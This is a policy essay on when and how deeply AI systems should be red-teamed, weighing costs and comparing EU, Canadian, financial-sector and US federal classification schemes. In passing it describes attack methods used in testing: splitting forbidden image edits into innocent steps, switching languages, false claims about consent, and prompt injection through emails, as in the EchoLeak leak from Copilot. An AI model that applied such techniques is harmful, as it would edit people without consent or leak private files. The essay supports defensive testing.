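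For a general image editor, a convincing demonstration has to include attacks, but these can be simple. Adult testers can upload photographs of themselves, so that nobody is edited without consent, and tell the system that the person pictured is a colleague who hasn't agreed. They can also try different languages or split a forbidden edit into innocent-looking steps. A provider should leave tests involving child abuse material to authorised specialists, because the preamble's permission for red-teaming depends on national law.

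Open-source developers worry about liability for what strangers do with their models. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) includes the view that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by others. The final law accepts part of this view by excluding significant technical modification, but providers must still prepare for simpler tricks. Red-teaming helps honest developers by giving them a record of the tricks they tried. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* also argues that outside technologists should be able to verify developers' claims about such testing.

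### What an exercise costs

The main objections to extending the duty are the money and staff it would require. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well. She prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. A start-up with six staff may leave the market if it can't afford lawyers and testers for every state, as large companies can.

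Few security companies publish prices for red-teaming an AI product, but we can estimate the cost roughly from wages. The median US information security analyst earned $124,910 in 2024, or about $60 an hour. Two analysts working for two weeks would cost $9,600 in wages, and perhaps $20,000 with overheads and a contractor's profit. Adding a child psychologist for a week might cost a few thousand dollars more. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. A two-week red team for a medium-impact system could therefore cost more than the Commission expected providers to spend on compliance and verification combined for a high-risk one.

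Contests look much cheaper. The organisers of the 2025 contest that Zou and colleagues describe offered $171,800 and received more than 62,000 successful attacks, or about $2.80 for each. In February 2025, Anthropic paid $55,000 to the people who beat its safeguards in a public challenge that took participants an estimated 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour. These figures understate the full cost because they exclude the organisers' staff and computing, and because most participants were unpaid. A contest for a homework tutor with 500 pupils would also not attract 2,000 volunteers.

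### When testing pays for itself

Red-teaming is worth its cost when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the share of such faults that the exercise would find and the company would fix, L is the loss that fixing the fault would avoid, and c is the cost of the exercise. The inputs below are illustrative.

| System and test | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Does it pay? |
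|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion with 200,000 teenage users, full exercise | 20% | 40% | $3 million | $240,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Assistant that reads 5,000 clients' files, full exercise | 10% | 50% | $500,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | Just |
| Fractions tutor with 500 pupils and no free chat, full exercise | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | No |
| The same tutor, shared automated tests | 2% | 30% | $100,000 | $600 | $500 | Just |

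Red-teaming the companion would be worthwhile even if the loss estimate were far too high. If the loss were a fifth as big, the exercise would still be worth $48,000, and the break-even loss is $312,500. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million, so testing would pay for itself if an unfixed fault had a 1 in 40 chance of leading to one death.

For the file assistant, the benefit of red-teaming is closer to the cost. If the company could fix only 30% of serious faults instead of 50%, the benefit would fall to $15,000, less than the exercise costs. If the company could still fix 50% but the chance of a fault doubled to 20%, the benefit would rise to $50,000. The share of serious faults the company can fix, d, matters as much as the other inputs. It is easy to overestimate, because a company may have no reliable way to fix a weakness that the testers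 find.

The formula also shows why a legal duty may be necessary. The clients bear most of the loss if their files leak. If the company expects to pay only a fifth of that loss, the exercise is worth $25,000 to everyone together but only $5,000 to the company, so a company that considered only its own money would not spend $20,000 on it. Liability can narrow this gap. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains that harmed users can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees under SB 243. But many of these users will never find out what happened, so they won't sue.

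### Scarce testers and lighter tests

Red-teaming is limited by the supply of good testers as well as by money. If two good testers could prevent $80,000 of expected harm at a hospital in the same two weeks, using them on the file assistant costs society $80,000, whatever their fee. Requiring red-teaming for too many products could also encourage routine exercises by people who don't expect to find anything.

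The severity of the shortage would depend on how widely the duty applied. The California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide. If 100 of them each had four major updates a year, and two people spent two weeks testing each update, the work would require about 35 full-time testers. If 100,000 businesses each had to commission one such exercise for an office assistant, it would require nearly 9,000. The obvious remedy is for the company that sells the assistant to have it tested once, and for each customer to check only the permissions and data sources it adds.

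Small providers could share most of the remaining work. A public body could maintain a set of simulated teenagers, crisis conversations and poisoned emails, and run the tests for a small fee. It could keep some of them secret so that companies couldn't train their products to pass. Cooley describes a new EU-level sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing AI, which will give start-ups and small companies priority access. The sandbox would be a natural place for these tests. They would catch common faults at a price a six-person company could pay, though they would miss faults specific to one product.

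A medium-impact product should have to undergo a full red-team exercise in two situations. The first is when it holds open-ended conversations with children or people in crisis and either remembers them or keeps them talking for hours. The second is when it reads text from strangers while it has access to private data and any way to send information out, including by loading an image. A companion for teenagers would meet the first condition, and Agentforce would meet the second. The fractions tutor would need only the shared tests unless its maker added a chat window.

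## How can several criteria be combined into one rule?

A regulator who accepts sector, autonomy, capability and vulnerable users as reasons to red-team must still decide what to do with a system that meets one criterion strongly or all four weakly. Governments have dealt with similar problems in three ways. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a list of factors to weigh. Canada's federal government scores each of its automated systems. EU financial supervisors select firms that must hire people to attack their systems. These methods were designed for other purposes, but anyone writing a rule for red-teaming AI systems can learn from their strengths and mistakes.

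### Weighing a list of factors

The EU AI Act's *Article 7* sets two conditions for adding a use to the high-risk list. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the systems already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission has to consider eleven factors:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it, or are likely to
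- what data it processes and how much, especially sensitive data such as health records
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- any harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about harm
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or one group in particular
- whether the people affected depend on the outcome, for example because they can't realistically opt out
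- whether those people are vulnerable or much less powerful than the organisation using the system, for example because of their age
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome
- how much good the system is likely to do
- how far existing EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress

The Act gives these factors no weights, so the Commission can act on one serious factor alone. A system that handles no sensitive data and always has a human override could still qualify if a mistake might kill someone. The Act also never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse, so a company can't play down discrimination against job applicants by pointing out that they can complain.

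For red-teaming, the main gap is that none of the eleven factors concerns attackers, so a chatbot that anybody can manipulate could look only as dangerous as a risk score that nobody can.

The first annual review of the list shows how the factors work in practice. The European Commission received 547 responses to its public consultation. About a fifth of respondents wanted new or wider categories, but the Commission proposed no additions to the high-risk list. For example, it argued convincingly that AI cameras that detect traffic offences pose less risk than the police tools already listed, because an administrative offence has less intrusive consequences than a crime.

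The Commission's answer on licences is weaker. One member state suggested adding AI that helps authorities decide who may drive, own a gun or work with explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" that these uses justified high-risk status and chose to monitor them. But a wrongly granted gun licence could lead to a death. Article 7 lets the Commission count potential harm as well as past harm, so it doesn't have to wait for incidents, which would keep the list permanently out of date.

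A list is easier for companies to use than the eleven factors behind it, because they can look up their product instead of arguing about the factors. But a list misses new uses, including most AI companions.

### Adding up a score

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make administrative decisions about people or businesses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this applies even if the system only assists an official who makes the final decision.

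According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the current version of the tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points come from six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
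| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Level I (little or no impact) covers systems that score up to 25% of the maximum, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

Suppose a system has 94 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 79.9, or 47%, and it moves down to Level II. With 61, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III, so one answer can change the level. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so a department could earn most of the points without making the system much harder to attack.

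Adding up points can also understate a grave danger. A system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which would put it at Level II. No real system would score zero in the other areas, but a very harmful one could still end up a level too low because its data and algorithm were simple.

A worse flaw, though easier to fix, is that the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This rewards departments for not finding out. Unknown answers should get the highest score until somebody has checked.

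The method's great advantage is that outsiders can check it, because departments must publish their results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps officials manage claims show 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and Level I, based on an older version of the questionnaire. A critic who thinks the level is too low can point to the answer that seems wrong. The questionnaire also covers the risk that someone will exploit the system, which the EU's factors leave out. The officials in charge call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

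The level determines how much outside scrutiny a system gets. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a Level I system needs no reviewer, Levels II and III need at least one expert, and Level IV needs at least two independent reports. Reviewers first check the department's answers, then examine its evidence on matters such as fairness, security and robustness, but they don't have to repeat its tests. The department must publish the review, or a summary, before deploying the system.

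The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also required a person to make the final decision at the top two levels. The department needed approval from its most senior official at Level III or from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at Level IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The level still affects peer review and human involvement.

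The testing requirement, however, is the same at every level. The 2023 directive required departments to develop ways of testing for unintended bias and other sources of unfairness. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed adding accuracy and human rights to these tests, but not resistance to attack. A Level IV system therefore gets more reviewers than a Level II system, but not necessarily a harder test.

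### Letting a supervisor choose

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer security of financial firms. DORA's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which testers study who might attack the firm and then use those attackers' methods on its live systems. These firms must be tested at least every three years, but the supervisor can change the frequency for a particular firm.

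Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), supervisors start with financial firms that must be tested by default. These include systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, the largest insurers and the main stock exchanges. A supervisor can exempt one of these firms if its impact, its importance to financial stability or its technology risks don't justify a test.

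Supervisors can also select firms outside the default group. They consider a firm's size, its connections to other firms, how easily customers could replace its services, the threats it faces, the complexity of its technology and its ability to detect attacks. A payment firm that handles €149 billion could therefore still be selected. The scheme's best feature is that it combines clear thresholds with judgement.

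The tests are demanding. Gathering intelligence on likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, and the attack must last at least 12 weeks. An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Most of the firm's staff don't know about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they did. If the testers get stuck, a small group inside the firm can give them access to the next system so they can find out what a more successful attacker could do.

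Under the law, as quoted on Cyberday's *Article 26* page, a firm that uses its own testers must hire outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outside testers. The tests are meant to reveal strengths and weaknesses, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page on the framework behind them, and firms don't pass or fail.

The best published results come from CBEST, a similar British scheme. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 tactics successfully, about 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched computers, weak passwords, passwords staff kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to verify callers. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that these gaps persist in some of the most heavily regulated institutions in the world.

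This is good evidence that attacks find weaknesses that remain despite strict supervision. It is weaker evidence that the tests make firms safer, because the regulators keep finding the same basic problems and don't report how many tactics failed. The findings also concern ordinary computer security, so they don't show how well such a scheme would work on AI.

Capacity is the obvious problem, because three testers working for 12 weeks make 36 person-weeks. A government that tested 1,000 AI systems this way every three years would need about 260 full-time testers with the right experience. The supervisor must also assign a test manager and an alternate to each test and take part in every phase. Even the rules for banks let firms use less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances, if they manage the extra risk.

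Two features of DORA would not suit a rule on testing AI before deployment. Its tests attack live systems, so they come too late. The three-year gap between tests is also long for AI, since a company that changes its model four times a year would release 12 versions in that time.

### Four systems, three methods

Consider four systems:

- A parole board uses a formula that predicts reoffending from official records.
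- A large company's agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays any below €10,000 without approval.
- A companion chatbot has a million teenage users and remembers what they tell it.
- A search tool lets managers search internal documents, including personnel files. It reads nothing from outsiders and can't send anything out.

Canada's directive would clearly cover only the parole score, and only if a federal body used it, but its arithmetic can be applied to all four. The points below are illustrative.

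| System | Impact (max. 52) | Data (max. 55) | Other areas (max. 62) | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole score | 44 | 30 | 36 | 110 (65%) | III |
| Invoice agent | 16 | 20 | 30 | 66 (39%) | II |
| Teen companion | 40 | 30 | 24 | 94 (56%) | III, or II with the deduction |
| Document search | 8 | 38 | 16 | 62 (37%) | II |

The next table compares these levels with the EU list and with what a supervisor would probably choose by applying criteria like DORA's to AI systems. The last column gives the answer for red-teaming.

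| System | EU high-risk list | Score | Supervisor | Would an attack reveal much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole score | Listed | III | Probably selects it | Very little |
| Invoice agent | Not listed | II | Selects it if enough money is at stake | Yes |
| Teen companion | Not listed | III or II | Selects it | Yes |
| Document search | Not listed | II | Probably leaves it out | A little |

The parole score needs a red team least of all the systems, because almost nobody can influence its inputs. All three methods still treat it as serious, because a mistake could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous. A supervisor considering the threats to the system might notice how few people can influence the inputs, but a list or a score based mainly on harm would assign the testers to the wrong system.

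The methods differ most on the companion chatbot. The EU list normally leaves it out because companionship is not a listed use. Under the score, its level depends on the mitigation points, which the company could earn with good privacy practices and wide consultation even if the chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager. A supervisor would probably select it because of the number and age of its users, but only if the law gave somebody the power to supervise chatbots.

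The invoice agent and the search tool get the same level, the agent because it can lose money and the search tool because it holds sensitive data. Adding up points misses dangers that come from a combination of features. Suppose the company lets the search tool read emails from outsiders and load images from the internet. Each change might add a few points and leave the tool at Level II, but together they would let a stranger steal personnel files.

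It also helps to rank systems by their highest danger rating instead of their total. Suppose a regulator rates two systems from 0 to 4 on five dangers. One gets 2 for everything, a total of 10. The other gets 4 for risk to life and 1 for everything else, a total of 8. A rule based on the highest rating would test the second system first because of its greater risk to life, whereas a rule based on the total would start with the first.

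Using the highest rating lets one generous or anxious judgement decide the result, so the regulator has to define each rating strictly. A mitigation should lower only the rating for the danger it addresses. For example, a spending limit would reduce the invoice agent's rating for financial loss, but not its rating for leaking bank details.

The three methods work better together than separately. Legislators could list the uses and combinations of features that always require red-teaming, so that most companies know whether they must do it. Companies would rate each remaining system by its worst danger. A supervisor could then require red-teaming for a system or exempt it, and publish the reasons. For a new kind of product, the supervisor could order tests for a year while legislators decided whether to add it to the list.

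### How deep should the testing go?

A rule also has to specify how much testing a system needs. The illustrative scheme below applies only to systems that an attacker or careless user could influence. It would exclude the parole score unless a language model produced the score's inputs from letters or interview notes.

| Tier | Worst plausible harm | Who tests | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated attack suite | Limited and mostly reversible | The provider or a shared public service | Run thousands of known attacks and reworded versions of them |
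| 2. Expert team | Serious harm to a few people, or a large financial loss | At least two people who did not build the system, for two weeks or more | Attack the complete system and adapt to its responses |
| 3. Independent team | Death, or serious harm to many people | Outsiders whom the supervisor has approved, for six weeks or more | Also attack the safeguards and human checks, then report to the supervisor |

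Each tier includes the tests in the tiers below it. The automated suite costs little to run and finds common faults, so the experts have more time for attacks that nobody has tried. The search tool would be in Tier 1, the invoice agent in Tier 2 and the companion in Tier 3. Putting every system in Tier 3 would waste testers' time on products where the exercise costs more than the harm it could prevent.

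The test would last six weeks, half of DORA's minimum, because the testers would attack one system instead of a whole bank. They could still borrow two of DORA's methods. Staff who approve the larger invoices shouldn't know when the test is happening, or they will read each one more carefully than usual. And if a filter blocks the testers for a week, the provider should let them past it so they can learn how much damage an attacker could do after getting through.

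It is difficult for testers to be independent of a provider that pays them. The Government of Canada treats both payment for a peer review and earlier work on the system as possible conflicts of interest. Few people will red-team a chatbot for six weeks without pay, so for Tier 3 the provider could pay the supervisor, who would then choose and pay the testers.

### What should bring a retest?

Both the Canadian and the financial rules require organisations to reassess or retest a system when it changes. Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in a fast-changing environment or reach Level III or IV. FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, describes testing critical systems at least once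 a year and again after incidents, upgrades and larger changes.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an AI system needs retesting, because a one-line change can matter more to an attacker than a complete redesign of the user interface. A system should be retested after any change that counts as a new deployment, meaning one that gives attackers a new way in or more to gain, and after any change that removes a protection.

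| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | The automated suite, then expert attacks wherever results got worse |
| New tool, wider permission or higher spending limit | Expert attempts to misuse it |
| New source of text from outsiders | Prompt injection through that source |
| New group of users, such as children | The full test for the tier those users require |
| Less human review | The attacks that reviewers used to stop |
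| An incident, or a new published attack | That attack and variants of it, within days |
| A year without any of these | The automated suite and a short expert exercise |

If the company raises the invoice agent's limit from €10,000 to €50,000, the software stays the same, but each forged invoice could bring in five times as much. Testers wouldn't need to repeat every test, but they should check whether the larger payments get past the bank's own controls. If the companion's developer extends its memory from a week to a year, testers should repeat the long simulated conversations, because the earlier ones couldn't show the effects of a year of memories. The annual test is meant to catch small changes that add up.

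A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the developer updates it. The contract should require notice, and the company can also run the automated suite every night. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks normally succeed. If the attempts are independent and nothing has changed, 35 or more will succeed on fewer than 1 night in 500. The company could call in its experts whenever the count reached 35, and would have a false alarm roughly once every two years.

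Urgent security fixes should not have to wait for a retest. The company should release the fix, run the automated suite the same day and have the experts check it afterwards, because leaving a known vulnerability open for two weeks is usually more dangerous than releasing a patch that only the suite has tested.

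## What happens when organisations classify their own systems?

Most of the rules described so far leave an organisation to decide whether its own system needs testing. US federal agencies must publish many of these decisions, so their record is the best evidence of how well self-classification works. The EU has nothing comparable yet, because its high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

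### The federal inventory

US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including some still in development and some already retired. They designated 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Another 110 were in categories presumed high-impact under White House memo M-25-21, but agencies decided these uses were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies therefore exempted about a fifth of the presumed uses, or more if some of the 445 were never on the presumed list. The proportion was close to half at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose January list included 46 such exemptions and 51 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*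 (2026).

Agencies that do related work classed very different shares of their AI uses as high-impact. The VA classed 59% of its uses that way, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed only 2 of its 447. The VA runs hospitals and HHS mostly doesn't, which explains some of the gap. But two is still surprisingly low, given that HHS listed 89 uses that support health and medical services.

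Officials applied the same test to similar uses and got different answers, which is the clearest sign of a problem. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that two Justice Department offices had listed what appears to be the same tool, a score called PATTERN that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted uses whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for any decision. At least one office in each pair must have misread the rule, even if everyone was honest.

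AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from the government's data file, counts 45 high-impact uses with established pre-deployment testing, 82 with testing in progress, and 318 with no answer about testing. Only 16 had an established way for people to appeal.

A blank doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required answers only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, so many blanks probably belong to pilots and unfinished projects. The consolidated file also seems to be missing some answers. The VA filled in the testing fields for 90 deployed uses in its own updated list and said it had complied, but the government-wide count of established tests is only half that.

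Brookings avoided the first problem by looking only at deployed high-impact uses. More than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Brookings counted "in process" as lacking, which is fair for a deployed system because unfinished testing can't protect the people the system has already affected.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Labor Department reported no active uses out of compliance. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own list showed that the independent review was not complete. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not yet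 published updates.

DHS's July update filled in most of the missing answers, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had also changed the status of several uses. The table shows these changes and some from April.

| Use | What the agency changed | Do the minimum practices still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Microsoft Copilot tools at an Energy Department laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact | No |
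| Records management at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | High-impact to not high-impact | No |
| Four high-impact uses at the VA | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | No, while nobody uses them |
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not | No |
| ICE's licence-plate reader | Deployed to pilot | Only where practicable, if the pilot is small and short |
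| ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond | Retired | No, because ICE has stopped using it |
| An airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact | Yes |

The deadline was meant to prompt some of these changes. ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019, and retiring a risky tool protects people at least as well as testing it. The VA's rollbacks may also have protected people.

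The relabelling of the licence-plate reader is harder to defend. DHS lists the tool as operational from September 2025, so ICE had used it for about ten months before relabelling it as a pilot. ICE gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". A pilot exemption makes sense for a new tool that a few people are trying out, but if an agency can apply it to a tool it has already deployed, it can avoid the deadline just by relabelling the tool.

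Few agencies used waivers, which let a chief AI officer drop a minimum practice for a particular system. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review of a document search tool, although it didn't classify the tool as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because they are more work than reclassifying a system. An agency has to report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify it every year.

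DHS has since made waivers easier to get. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive, in force since September, that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's limits should still apply to the testing rules. Those limits would not prevent the officer from waiving a ban that exists only in the directive.

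### Two disputed tools

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to CBP's systems, which return possible matches from government records. DHS classed the app as high-impact, so the dispute is about when agents started using it. ICE's entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Mobile Fortify*, lists the app as in operation since 20 May 2025. In early 2026, pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the fail-safe and the appeal process were all still "in progress".

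The memo M-25-21 gave agencies a year to comply, so ICE agents could use a new face-matching app for over ten months before anyone had to finish its "pre-deployment" tests. ICE introduced the app after the memo came out, and new systems should have had to comply from their first day. A grace period is reasonable for old systems that people already depend on.

ICE's entry also states that ICE had not tested the matching models, because CBP runs them. CBP could measure the models' accuracy on a standard set of photographs, but the app's results also depend on how ICE's agents take pictures in the street and what they do with a doubtful match. One agency has to be responsible for testing the whole system, because otherwise each can assume the other has done it.

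The classification of ELITE, another tool used by ICE, is in dispute. The software company Palantir supplies the tool, which uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. DHS presumed ELITE to be high-impact but then exempted it, on the grounds that it outputs only "normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for decisions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes an app that ICE agents use to map "potential deportation targets" in an area, and argues that the department's reliance on human review rests on a fallacy. If agents use such a map to choose which door to knock on, an address can matter a great deal. DHS may be right that officers check the address against other evidence first, but a test of how often they catch a wrong one would be much more convincing than the department's statement in a spreadsheet.

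### Why self-classification favours the exemption

Suppose an official wants to use an AI tool that flags loans for possible fraud. If she classes it as high-impact, her team has to test it, assess its effects, find an independent reviewer, train the staff and set up an appeal process. The work comes out of her budget and delays her launch. Most of the benefit goes to borrowers whom the tool might wrongly flag, and they may never learn that AI was involved. If she decides the tool is not high-impact, she has to write a justification. The chief AI officer can overrule her, but M-25-21 also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI use.

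A purely self-interested organisation would claim the exemption whenever complying would cost more than the expected cost of having the exemption overturned. That expected cost is q × f, where q is the chance of a reversal and f is what a reversal would cost the organisation. If complying costs $25,000, a reversal would cost $100,000 and the chance of one is 5%, claiming the exemption has an expected cost of $5,000. Complying would be cheaper only if the chance of a reversal exceeded 25%.

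An organisation can wrongly exempt its own system without anyone lying. Whether a fraud score is "a principal basis" for a decision is a matter of judgement, and people who have spent months on a tool tend to judge in its favour. The best evidence of the score's influence would come from an experiment in which staff decide some cases with it and some without it. But the exemption lets organisations skip this kind of testing, so they often have to classify the tool before they know how much it influences staff decisions.

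In August 2026, the US personnel office, OPM, encouraged agencies to apply the exemption to hiring. It advised that AI for evaluating applicants usually isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) quotes the office's chief information officer, who thinks "overly cautious" agencies had treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replies that a tool which summarises candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job. He is right, especially since people who review an AI's suggestions often go along with its mistakes, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. The European Commission's draft guidelines reach the opposite conclusion to OPM's about a similar tool.

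### Did the first lists cast too wide a net?

Agencies may have been correcting mistakes. Under President Biden, the equivalent class covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed it to AI that serves as a principal basis for an outcome, so some systems should have left the class. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 85% of the uses in the old class stayed in the new one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded 8.

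The Copilot tools at the Energy Department's laboratory are an example of a plausible correction. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most of its uses have no significant effect on anyone's rights. If every such tool needed an appeal process, officials would waste time they could spend on face recognition.

If agencies changed classifications only to correct mistakes, we would expect them to give reasons, but not all of them did. DHS said it had downgraded a visa database with face recognition because officers use it as an advanced search function. CBP gave no reason for downgrading its identity tool for travellers, and erased safeguard answers that it had already filled in. Many of the changes came close to a deadline, but this is weak evidence either way, because a deadline also makes careful officials check their lists. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded only 8, which doesn't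 settle the question either, because a narrower definition would produce the same pattern. But nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. A mistake by one of these tools could send agents to an innocent person or make them overlook a dangerous one, so the department should have to show that each downgrade was right.

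The early lists probably included too many ordinary tools, and some agencies probably used the corrections to avoid work. The published data can't show how common each was, which is a good reason to require an explanation for every downgrade.

An agency can be right to downgrade a system from high-impact even though the system still needs red-teaming. Copilot may have no direct effect on anyone's rights, but the EchoLeak attack used an email to make it leak internal files. The high-impact class wasn't designed to identify systems that outsiders can manipulate, so a red-teaming duty based on it would miss some of them even if agencies applied it honestly.

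### Companies that can't tell which class they are in

European companies will soon make similar decisions when they consider the Article 6(3) exemption from the AI Act's high-risk class. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

Providers must register exempted systems in an EU database, so authorities will know which ones to check. But the database won't include systems whose providers decided they were not on the high-risk list. A company that describes its product as a "writing assistant" rather than a recruitment tool doesn't need an exemption, so it has nothing to register.

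Many companies trying in good faith to classify their systems have struggled. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 business systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not tell for the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates the final law, the Article 6(3) exemption and the Commission's draft guidelines, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The Omnibus has also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a change Cooley describes as a way to stop companies from classifying too many products as high-risk. The examples in the draft guidelines should reduce the uncertainty, but nobody seems to have repeated the study since they came out.

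New York City lets private companies classify their own hiring software. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish a yearly bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring, but they decide whether their software does this. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. As with the blanks in the federal inventory, a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software doesn't count. Wright and colleagues concluded that an outsider can't tell which, and neither can an inspector who looks only at websites.

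### How to check a self-classification

Under the presumption in M-25-21, an agency must at least argue for an exemption. The presumption would be stronger if a system stayed in the class until a reviewer outside the programme agreed to remove it. That would slow down obvious cases such as the Copilot tools, but the exemption could take effect if the reviewer hadn't objected within, say, 30 days.

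Publishing reasons takes little effort and already does some good. Critics can dispute the exemption for ELITE because DHS explained it, but they can only guess at the reasoning for CBP's identity tool. OMB's reporting rules forbid agencies to withhold an entry just to avoid embarrassment. They should also require an agency that downgrades a system to leave its old answers in place. Officials soon learn which phrases work, though, which weakens this remedy. Agencies justified more than half the downgrades that Brookings found by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

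Someone therefore has to check whether the reasons are true. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes such a check by the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) in September 2026. The agency was running a pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and also found that the pilot wasn't in the agency's inventory. The agency accepted all six of his office's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. A reviewer who had only read the inventory would have missed the pilot, so outside reviewers also need access to contracts and staff.

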